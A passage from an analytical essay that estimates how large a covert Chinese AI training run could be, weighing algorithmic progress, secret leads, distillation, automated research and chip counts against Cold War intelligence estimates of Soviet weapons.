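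Better data may account for much of the difference. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares the effects of two changes, replacing GPT-2's model design with a recent one and replacing 2019 training text with 2025 text, and attributes most of the gain to the newer text. But it says it would be naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less. If data does account for most of the progress, however, some secret advances will be collections of carefully filtered text too large for anyone to leak from memory.

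The low end of the range is less well established than the several estimates between 3 and 4 can make it look. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three of them don't all measure the same thing, since two concern training, while the third concerns the cost of running models and mostly reflects distillation.

### What a secret lead is worth

Suppose a state has methods that nobody else has, and that the rest of the world would need t years to develop them. If methods improve by a factor of r each year, the secret multiplies the state's effective compute by:

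**r<sup>t</sup>**

| Yearly rate (r) | Six-month lead | One-year lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 6 | 36 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 60 | 7.7 | 60 | 3,600 |

A training run on 10% of the chips inside China could reach about 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days, while a frontier run at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup>. To match the frontier run in effective compute, the Chinese developers would need methods 5.6 times as efficient as everyone else's. That would take a lead of about 19 months if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, just under a year if it grows 6-fold, and five months if it grows 60-fold.

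The 16 and 60 rates shouldn't be used in this calculation, though. Followers can move quickly partly because they have a stronger model to copy and proof that their goal is achievable. A state that is secretly ahead has neither, so a range of 3 to 10 is more defensible for a lead beyond the known frontier.

The higher rates are relevant to how few chips a secret programme would need to reproduce something that already exists. Matching Grok 4 with the methods of its time would take about 165,000 H100s running for 100 days at 35% utilisation. A year later the requirement would be:

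| Yearly rate | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|
| 3 | 55,000 |
| 6 | 28,000 |
| 16 | 10,000 |
| 60 | 2,800 |

A cluster of 2,800 H100s needs less than 4 megawatts, far too little to stand out in satellite images. That number probably understates the chips a follower would need to match Grok 4, because a small model tuned to match it on benchmarks may be worse at other work. Still, even if a chip count rules out a secret frontier model, the state may have enough chips to secretly match last year's frontier models.

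### Why shared progress shrinks the lead

The formula assumes that the secret programme keeps to itself everything that a whole field would discover in t years. In practice much of the progress is public, and both sides benefit from it. If r is 16, methods double in efficiency four times a year. If three of those four doublings come from published work, a one-year lead is worth only a factor of 2. More generally:

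**secret advantage = r<sup>t × private share</sup>**

The private share is the fraction of doublings in algorithmic efficiency that others don't get. If half of progress is private, a one-year lead has the same effect as having 1.7 times as much compute when efficiency triples each year, or 2.4 times as much when it grows sixfold.

The published rates are also a poor measure of one developer's advantage over another. The 2024 model from Ho and colleagues assumes that all laboratories have equally good software on any given date. This is clearly false, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and a secret lead consists of the differences that the model leaves out. The rates also reflect the combined work of many laboratories, so a closed team with a small share of the world's researchers should produce only part of that progress.

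American companies have secret methods too. If private methods made a Chinese programme's compute four times as effective and an American company's three times as effective, the net Chinese advantage would be a factor of about 1.3. An American analyst may know the American figure, but only if the company shares it with the government.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A secret method may also be worth less to a state with few chips than to one with many. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold improvement that the 3x rate implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Those innovations explained less than a factor of 10, and published estimates for other innovations contributed less than another factor of 10, so the total improvement at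 small scale was under 100-fold.

The rest seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. The most important was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Gundlach and colleagues found that it was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design, at a low level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models used in 2023, they put the advantage at 352 times. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text improved efficiency by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the improvement they could reconstruct.

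Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, at least five orders of magnitude short of the largest runs to which the results are extrapolated, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple formula to show what an extreme version would mean:

**capability = min(A, T) × T**

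In this model, capability depends on min(A, T), the smaller of method quality (A) and training compute (T). A state with A and T both at 10 has a capability of 100. If it secretly improves its methods tenfold, its capability stays at 100 because min(A, T) is still 10. The better methods won't help until the state gets more chips.

This restraint is weaker for China than it first appears. A 100-day run on 10% of the country's chips would be almost 70,000 times as large as the 2023 benchmark that Gundlach and colleagues used, so Chinese developers can already get the full benefit of the transformer. Scale would limit them only in using new methods whose benefits start near or above the size of today's largest runs. Such methods may exist, but nobody can list them in advance.

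Past results may also reflect what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers found methods suited to large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. A state that expected to stay short of chips would look for methods suited to smaller runs.

### How much computing does discovery take?

Chip limits could also restrain a rival by leaving it too little computing power for experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He added up the computing power used for each original paper and checked which innovations a limit would have prevented. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or a limit of eight H100s, would still have allowed about half of them.

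The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which one H100 at 35% utilisation could do in 32 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible computing in total, although some required many chips for a short test. Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

His count leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and the private work of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The requirements are also growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and 1,000 H100s.

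Even a high failure rate wouldn't put that out of China's reach. If 99 such experiments failed for each one that succeeded, all 100 would take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. 100,000 H100s, about 3% of the chips in the country, could do that in 33 days. A covert programme with only 10,000 H100s would need most of a year, and would have no chips left to train a model during that time.

The transformer illustrates both Barnett's results and those of Gundlach and colleagues. A small team could invent it with little compute, but its full value became clear only in much larger runs. A developer with few chips might therefore find a great method without recognising its value. It might also overrate a weak one. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. A programme with few chips can't easily tell which of its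 discoveries will work at large scale.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

A state with many talented researchers might compensate for scarce chips by designing better experiments and running fewer of them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company shifts between researchers and computing power when their relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, more of one can largely make up for less of the other, while at zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions.

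The basic model estimates the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power at 2.58. At that value, if researchers become 10% more expensive relative to computing power, a company uses about 28% more computing power per researcher. The other model, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first estimate implies that a state short of chips could compensate by hiring more researchers, while the second implies that the extra researchers would mostly be waiting for chips.

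The data don't establish which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and public figures for research computing are so scarce that Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one third of training compute. Under that assumption, a company has enough computing power for the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year, so the data can't show what happens when that number changes. The near-zero estimate is therefore especially weak. An analyst setting a ceiling should assume that researchers can replace a good part of the missing computing power, because the opposite assumption could make the ceiling too low.

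### The possibility of a cheap breakthrough

All these limits are inferred from methods that people have already found. A rival could in principle discover a new one that takes little compute to test, works well at small scale and greatly reduces the compute needed for training, and a count of its chips would not rule this out.

The Epoch AI review argues that such a method is probably hard to find, since otherwise someone would have found it already. This is reasonable for the next year or two, because every laboratory would profit from cheaper training. It is less persuasive over a longer period, or for a state whose shortage of compute pushes it towards different ideas. Barnett also expects scarcity to redirect research towards methods that need less compute.

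The largest known advances give some idea of how much a single secret advance could add. The shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved results on some benchmarks by about as much as a 10-fold increase in pre-training compute, though these models cost more to run. At the compute levels of 2017, the transformer was equivalent to about a 77-fold increase in compute. If a Chinese programme secretly made an advance equivalent to a 10-fold increase, its training run on 10% of the country's chips would have an effective compute of 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, nearly twice that of a frontier run at the end of 2026.

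A rival state would also have to keep the advance to itself. The transformer's inventors published it. OpenAI did not publish the full recipe for o1, its first reasoning model, but DeepSeek came close to matching the model within months. A secret tenfold advance is worth including when testing any estimated ceiling on concealed capability, but one every year would be unprecedented.

### How methods spread between countries

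*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, explains why methods are hard to keep secret. A finished model is a very large file that a company can lock down on a few servers, whereas a method exists in code, documents, messages and the memories of everyone who has worked with it. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short, and experts at RAND's workshop thought that one as important as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

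The study identifies 44 ways to obtain a method and five levels of protection against them. The experts rated human routes, such as spies and careless employees, as highly feasible even for weak attackers. The lower levels resemble good practice at a technology company. The two highest may require isolated buildings with shielding against stray electronic signals, government vetting of staff, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. A state that protected a method this thoroughly would create some of the outward signs it was trying to avoid, and would probably slow its own research.

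Using a stolen method still requires chips, data and skilled engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek as an example of methods offsetting a hardware disadvantage, since its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models despite being trained with about a tenth of the compute. But DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million for V3 excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts put its total hardware spending well above $500 million.

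A secret method also stops giving an advantage once others discover it independently, which limits how far a secret lead can grow. The RAND study notes that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. If outsiders rediscover each method after six months on average, a five-year secret programme has a lead of roughly six months. At sixfold progress a year, that lead would be a factor of 2.4, compared with nearly 8,000 for five years of unshared progress.

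The AI Futures Project built its plan for a US–China agreement partly around this difference between chips and methods. It prefers to make the open projects more capable by adding chips rather than improving methods, because a covert project could obtain the methods but not the chips. Even if every method leaked, the covert project in its scenario would still have only 1/200 as many chips for research as the open ones. To make up for that with secret methods, it would need a lead of almost five years at a rate of 3x a year, or about three years at 6x.

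This is a good argument for expecting a small covert project to remain behind, but it is weaker for a rival with only a few times fewer chips. A cautious analyst should assume that such a rival has every method known to the best laboratories in the analyst's own country, through publication, hiring or theft, and allow for some secret methods as well.

### What distillation adds

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, the stronger model, and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

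The saving from distillation applies mainly to capabilities that already exist, because a distilled model doesn't normally surpass the model it learns from. The catch-up rates of 16 and 60 already include distilled models, so multiplying them by a further gain from distillation would count that gain twice.

Distillation from a foreign company's model also leaves records with that company. The company can look for unusual patterns of questions, block accounts and tell its government. A rival can avoid this by using a model that anyone can download, or by spreading its questions over many accounts. The rival can't distil a model the company keeps entirely internal unless it steals the model first.

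### When AI systems do the research

A state with few chips could also use AI systems as researchers. Whitfill and Wu describe the supply of research labour in that case as:

**research labour = human researchers + (inference compute × algorithmic efficiency ÷ compute needed per AI researcher)**

Running many AI researchers could take few chips. At the speeds SemiAnalysis measured on Nvidia's GB300 racks, one H100e produces between 2.8 million and 13 million tokens an hour. An AI researcher writing 100 tokens a second without stopping would produce 360,000 an hour, so 1,000 H100e could run between 8,000 and 36,000 of them. The most capable models run more slowly, and writing quickly doesn't guarantee good research. Even so, a covert programme could probably run far more AI researchers than it had chips for their experiments.

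Whether so many AI researchers would help depends on whether research labour can replace experiments, and the spending data doesn't show whether it can. If it can't, the extra researchers soon run out of useful work. If it can, better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers, who may then find still better methods.

Any work that still needs people would also slow the programme. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves two limits on research capacity under its assumptions. In the notation here, L is human labour, X is the labour that computing power can supply, and α is the share of research tasks that AI can do:

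**research capacity ≤ L + X**

**research capacity ≤ L ÷ (1 − α)<sup>1/(1 − σ)</sup>**

σ, which is below 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Suppose σ is 0.5. If AI can do half the tasks, research capacity can't exceed 4 times what people could do alone, even with unlimited compute. If AI can do 90% of them, the cap rises to 100 times. The second limit becomes much less useful as AI gets close to doing every task. The first limit is more likely to matter for a state with few chips, because its X is small.

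Forecasts of how much automation would speed up progress differ widely. The Epoch AI review forecasts that a shortage of computing power will prevent a runaway acceleration, but gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a lack of training data would slow such an acceleration without stopping it. Even if automation only doubled the pace, a one-year secret lead would contain two years' worth of progress, which is a factor of 9 instead of 3 at the lowest rate, or 36 instead of 6 at the next.

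Automation would also make a programme harder to detect. Foreign analysts can notice when leading scientists stop publishing, but not when a ministry starts more copies of a model. Chips running AI researchers look much like chips serving ordinary customers. Fewer people would also know the secret. At the higher of the two leak rates used earlier, a two-year project known to 500 people has about a 2% chance of being exposed by a leak, and one known to 50 people has about a 0.2% chance.

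## How accurate were past estimates of hidden weapons programmes?

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies estimated Soviet weapons from what they could see from outside, such as power lines, factories and aircraft on parade. Later disclosures show that their best estimates were within about 10% of the truth, but in the worst case they expected at least 35 times as many missiles as the Soviet Union deployed. They were also slow to grasp the size of a biological weapons programme that looked like a civilian drug industry.

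### A power grid in a magazine photograph

In the summer of 1958 the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* printed a photograph of the control room for the Urals electricity grid. A large diagram on the wall showed the region's power stations and lines, with tape over the names and meters. Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once controlled the flow of power around Boston, wanted to know how much electricity reached three nuclear sites in the Urals. A plant's output of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb, is proportional to the power it uses.

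His colleague Henry Lowenhaupt describes in *The Decryption of a Picture* how Reeves read the diagram. He first recognised a hydroelectric station near Perm, because its connections matched a drawing in a Soviet trade journal. From there he followed power lines whose construction the Soviet press had reported. British visitors had counted five generators at one station and eight at another, and the diagram had the same numbers of symbols in the right places. A Soviet anniversary book mentioned a 102-mile line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and found that the line must end at Verkh Neyvinsk, where the Soviets enriched uranium. He used more than 100 published references, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and photographs from spy balloons.

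In July 1959, three months after he finished, an American U-2 spy plane flew over the region:

| Site | Reeves's estimate | What the U-2 found |
|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk (enriched uranium) | 1,000 MW, ±15% | Estimate about 10% too high |
| Kyshtym (plutonium) | 150 MW, ±30% | Hidden by cloud |
| Nizhnyaya Tura (purpose unknown) | Up to 100 MW | A factory and store for nuclear weapons |

The result for Verkh Neyvinsk was well inside Reeves's range. But this is only one success, reported by a colleague, and the check was itself an interpretation of photographs. Reeves also could not tell from the power supply what the third site was for.

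*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes much the same technique for AI. Inspectors or spies would measure the energy reaching a data centre and use it to estimate FLOP. The paper warns that coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

### Bombers the Soviets never built

At an air display in 1955, the Soviet Union seems to have flown the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the stands repeatedly in different formations. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, observers thought they had seen at least 20 and, allowing for aircraft under repair, assumed there might be 40. US agencies jointly estimated that 40 were in service at the start of 1956. Later that year, the CIA concluded in a report that the Soviets had built at most 27 by then, partly because observers had seen so few at the Moscow factory.

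The forecast was much less accurate. The agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 Bison and 300 Bear heavy bombers by mid-1959. It never had more than 150 heavy bombers, plus about 50 that it used as tankers, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

The agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would build long-range bombers in large numbers because they assumed Moscow would regard a stronger ability to attack American nuclear forces as essential. The estimate also warned that the Soviets might concentrate on missiles instead, which they did.

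The CIA corrected the error with better evidence about factories. It studied U-2 photographs of aircraft plants, and by 1957 it was basing its figures on deliveries it had observed. Its *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* recommends treating those figures as minimums.

### The missile gap

The next scare was about intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country was mass-producing the missiles. In June of that year, a CIA paper presented the claim as fact.

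Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, compare the agencies' forecast of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have:

| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 91 |

The forecast ranged from the output of one missile factory to the output of two. It therefore covered uncertainty about how many missiles the Soviets could make, but not the possibility that they would choose to make very few. Their first missile, the SS-6, was huge and could not be kept fuelled for long, so they decided to wait for a better design.

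In August 1960, US agencies disagreed about how many missile launchers the Soviets would have by mid-1963, but all their estimates were too high. The Army and Navy expected 200, the CIA's director 400 and the Air Force 700, while the true figure was 91. They had all assumed that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 missile widely, and they had reason to, since the Soviets kept testing it. An outsider who treated 200 to 700 as the range of uncertainty would therefore have missed the true figure.

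Some CIA analysts were puzzled by how little they could find. One of them, Roland Inlow, calculated that a large missile force would take up to 500,000 construction workers to build. A review of about 95 suspected launch sites had confirmed only the test range. The Air Force replied that the agencies were failing to collect the evidence. U-2s had indeed missed large parts of the country, which made the argument hard to settle.

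American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was probably still too high. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the scare partly to how strongly the Soviet successes of 1957 had influenced analysts, politicians and the public.

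An analyst estimating AI capability would repeat the mistake by treating a factory's capacity as its output. SMIC, for example, may be able to make far more logic dies than Huawei can turn into finished chips. A capacity figure is a poor forecast of output, but it can still serve as an upper limit, and the missile forecast would have been correct if used that way.

### When the Soviets had more than expected

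Other estimates from the same period would have failed as ceilings:

| | Estimate | Actual | Actual ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-range bombers, late 1950s | About 700 | More than twice as many | More than 2 |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers | 250, then no growth | 709 by 1964 | 2.8 |

Garthoff attributes this error to analysts' assumptions more than to a shortage of information. American analysts cared most about weapons that could reach the United States and assumed that Soviet planners did too. They regarded forces aimed at Europe and Asia as peripheral, although American bases there were close to Soviet territory. SemiAnalysis made a similar mistake when it dismissed the cheaper memory that Huawei probably later used.

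The agencies also overestimated the Soviet army because of one wrong assumption. They were about right that it had 175 divisions, but they believed the divisions were on average at 70% of full strength, when the true average was about half that. Satellite estimates of AI data centres have the same weakness when the share of filled racks is unknown.

Satellites greatly improved the counting of missiles. An estimate published by the State Department gave 205 to 235 Soviet intercontinental launchers for mid-1964, and Garthoff puts the true figure at 209. Forecasts remained poor. In 1964 the CIA expected "some hundreds of launchers" by the end of the decade, but the Soviets were building much faster and had about 1,450 by 1971. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, forecasts in the 1960s were too low by about as many launchers as the earlier ones had been too high.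 Analysts may have become too cautious after the recent embarrassment of an overestimate.

### Warheads and enriched uranium

Analysts could use satellites to count launchers, but not warheads in storage. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, estimated that the Soviet Union had about 33,000 nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reported Phasing Out Older Warheads*. Four years later Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, said the stockpile had peaked at 45,000 in 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought* reports that this was 12,000 more than most people had believed.

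The US government's public figures were also low. In December 1991 the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, assumed there were 25,000 to 30,000 Soviet warheads, which he called a "ballpark figure", according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991*. Mikhailov's account implies there were still 32,000 in May 1993, after several years of cuts.

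The error was larger for uranium. Mikhailov said Russia had more than 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. A ceiling based on the common estimate would have been less than half that. Outsiders have never fully audited his numbers, and he had some reason to overstate them because Russia was then arranging to sell 500 tonnes to the United States. Still, the common estimate could plausibly have been that far off.

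A change of method may explain part of the uranium error. Verkh Neyvinsk originally used gaseous diffusion, but from the 1960s the Soviet Union replaced diffusion with centrifuges, which need less than a tenth as much electricity for the same enrichment. An analyst who estimated output from electricity use and still assumed diffusion would have underestimated a 100 MW centrifuge plant, which could produce as much as a 1,000 MW diffusion plant. Similarly, better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given AI capability, so estimates of capability based on older methods would be too low.

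### A weapons programme that looked like medicine

The 1956 American estimate that predicted 700 heavy bombers also had a paragraph on Soviet biological weapons. It listed anthrax, plague, tularaemia and brucellosis as the main diseases under study but gave no quantities. It also noted that most biological agents don't keep well, so the Soviets would have to make them when needed. An enemy looking for a large stockpile might therefore find nothing, even if the factories were ready.

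In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and soon afterwards it greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and medicines. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The same fermenters could grow bacteria for medicine or for weapons, so photographs of a plant could not show which it was making.

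Western governments had warnings of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found the explanation plausible. Years of outside observation did not show Western intelligence how large the programme was. That became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the programme's Biopreparat network, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

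### Iraq's aluminium tubes

Outside estimates of Iraq's nuclear programme were first too low and then too high. International inspectors largely missed the secret programme until 1991 (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*). A decade later, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding it, though it no longer existed. The earlier failure probably made analysts readier to believe this.

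In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy up to 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminium. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. The tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for a good centrifuge, but their dimensions matched those of an artillery rocket that Iraq already made.

The joint US intelligence estimate of October 2002 treated aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy as important evidence of a nuclear weapons programme. Most agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its programme and would probably have a weapon between 2007 and 2009 if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. After the invasion in 2003, American investigators found no revived nuclear programme and concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets.

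UN sanctions banned the tubes whatever their purpose, so Iraq would have hidden the purchase in either case. Its secrecy had seemed suspicious, but the likelihood ratio for that secrecy was close to 1. Similarly, export controls give a Chinese company that smuggles Nvidia chips a reason to hide the purchase even if it only wants to run a shopping app.

### Nuclear archaeology

Inspectors can sometimes work out how much fissile material a state made, even long after production ended. The main technique, nuclear archaeology, applies to reactors that contain blocks of graphite. The neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium also change the mix of isotopes (versions of an element with different weights) in the graphite's trace impurities, such as boron and titanium. Inspectors take small samples from several places, measure the isotopes and calculate how many neutrons passed through. They then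 use a computer model of the reactor to convert this into the total plutonium the reactor made over its lifetime.

Specialists give an uncertainty of a few per cent for this method. That is far better than most Cold War estimates, but if a state had made 100 tonnes of plutonium, an error of 3% would be 3 tonnes, enough for about 750 bombs at 4 kilograms each. The past production of enrichment plants is harder to reconstruct, because inspectors have to rely on operating records and leftover uranium, and a state may have falsified the records or mixed the leftovers.

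Inspectors have used related methods to detect a false declaration. North Korea told them in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, but the inspectors' samples contained material of different ages, which showed that it had done so several times.

Nuclear archaeology requires access to the reactor, and no comparable method exists for AI. A used chip holds no lasting physical record of how many operations it performed or which model it trained. Data-centre logs are the nearest equivalent, and an operator can delete them. The monitoring devices that Baker and colleagues describe could create a more reliable record, but only from the day someone installs them.

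### Are AI chips more like uranium or microbes?

AI hardware resembles fissile material in some respects and biological work in others:

| | AI chips | Fissile material | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity of inputs | High for the best chips and their memory | High for enriched uranium and plutonium | Low, because a small sample can multiply |
| Size of footprint | Large for a frontier cluster | Large for most production plants | Often one ordinary building |
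| Civilian use | Nearly all chips | Common for reactor fuel, rare for weapons-grade uranium | Nearly all the equipment |

Chips and fissile material can both be counted because they are scarce. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and only a few countries can enrich uranium on a large scale. Wasil and colleagues point out that a state could still get around customs records by making its own chips or using older ones. The starting culture for a biological programme, by contrast, may fit in a test tube.

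Nuclear sites and AI data centres also have similar physical footprints. *Cold War Atomic Intel*, a study in the CIA's journal, describes how the Soviet Union put its nuclear cities deep in forests and left them off maps, but it still had to supply them with power. The CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods* lists what an analyst hoped to learn from a photograph of a nuclear plant, including its electricity use, cooling water, layout and size. Analysts now look for most of the same things at an AI data centre.

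Allison and Herzog explain that monitors concentrate on fissile material because a state can assemble the weapon in a small laboratory. The closest AI counterpart to weapon assembly is algorithmic research, which can also take place in an ordinary office. But better algorithms directly reduce the number of chips a rival needs, whereas a bomb programme needs fissile material however good its design is.

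AI chips are most similar to biological equipment in that both can serve civilian or weapons purposes. Weapons-grade uranium has so few civilian uses that a large undeclared stock is suspicious in itself, but nobody would be alarmed to find 10,000 AI chips in a commercial data centre.

Chips are easier to monitor than uranium in one respect, because a rival needs so many of them that an inspector could lose track of a much larger share before the missing part became dangerous. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb, which is 0.002% of a 1,200-tonne stock. A cluster of 100,000 H100 equivalents would take more than 3% of the chips in China.

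### Where the comparison fails

An error in estimating 1950s production of fissile material still matters today, because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years and plutonium-239 about 24,000. Old mistakes in counting AI chips matter less over time when judging whether a rival is ahead, because chips wear out and frontier training runs need more compute. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a hidden cluster that could carry out a full frontier run today will be able to do only 1/125 of one in three years, even if none of its chips fail.

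But a hidden cluster also becomes more capable as training methods improve. The lowest common estimate is that they become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the same chips could in three years train a model that would need 27 times as much computing power today. If bomb designs improved that quickly, the uranium needed for a bomb would fall from 25 kilograms to less than one kilogram in three years. A government worried about a fixed danger, such as a model that can disable a power grid, would have to tolerate fewer missing chips each year.

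Monitoring has rarely improved that quickly. Allison and Herzog observe that nuclear detection tends to advance in bursts after a crisis, as it did with the first spy satellites and after the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991. American intelligence agencies took almost four years, from December 1957 to September 1961, to correct their estimates of Soviet missiles. At its recent growth rate, frontier training compute would grow about 400-fold in that time.

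## How tight is the combined bound?

The size of a secret Chinese training run depends on how many chips China has, what share of them it uses, how heavily and for how long it runs them, and how good its methods are. The chip count is one of the smaller sources of uncertainty, although analysts have put most of their effort into estimating it.

### One calculation from start to finish

The starting point is ChinaTalk's count of April 2026, which mostly covers chips supplied by the end of 2025. The assumptions are:

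- Chips inside China: 1.8 million H100e
- Concentration share: 10%, with all of those chips able to work on one run
- Speed: 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for each H100e, in 16-bit arithmetic
- Utilisation: 35%
- Duration: 100 days
- Methods: as efficient as those of the best American developers

If the whole stock worked on a single run, it could perform:

1,800,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 5.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP

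A tenth of the stock could perform 5.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Nobody has published an estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026. If the compute used in frontier training runs has kept growing fivefold a year, a run at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and matching it would take nearly every chip in the April count.

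A 10% share is high by commercial standards. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. If 72% of them were in the United States, in line with its share of chips since 2022, the American total was 11.5 million. Anthropic was using roughly 1.2 million, about a tenth of that total, to serve customers and run experiments as well as to train models. A tenth of China's April stock would fill Huawei's Horinger campus more than twice over. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the campus has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 and expects it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

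### Newer counts of the chips

The April count is now too low. Adding known deliveries through September brings the stock inside China to about 2.9 million H100e, and two newer estimates are higher.

One estimate, from the think tank IFP, puts China's rented computing power in 2026 at about 1 million H100e, according to ServerNews. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that IFP attributes nearly a quarter of China's total to rented chips and another fifth to smuggled chips. These figures imply a total somewhat above 4 million H100e, with more than 3 million in China.

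ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in late November, implies a much larger stock. It estimates that China rents about 1.2 million H100e, roughly a fifth of China's supply. That would put the total at about 6 million, with 4.8 million in China. Known deliveries account for less than half of the increase since April, so most of it probably reflects a new model. ChinaTalk calls the numbers illustrative.

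Smuggling may also be higher than the 2025 estimates suggest. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) claims that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that is IT power, it could run about 1.2 million H100e if the chips are H100s, or 1.8 million H100e if they are the Blackwell chips used at Colossus 2. Much of the evidence is private, but some comes from trade statistics. The value of servers China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China, because China counts where goods were made and Taiwan counts where it shipped them. Servers shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is far too high for ordinary machines.

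Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, though not all of it went directly to China. At $400,000 each, that would buy 27,500 servers with eight Blackwells apiece, or about 550,000 H100e in total. This is a little above Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 smuggled in 2025, so the trade data support continued smuggling at about the same rate more clearly than they support the 1.5 gigawatts.

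Evidence about buildings and electricity doesn't narrow the range. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, and its own count is more than 24 gigawatts. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, 3 million H100e would need about 6.3 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of the capacity in that count.

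A reasonable central estimate for late 2026 is 3 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.9 to 4.8 million. A tenth of the central estimate, 300,000 H100e, could perform 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days.

### Changing one assumption at a time

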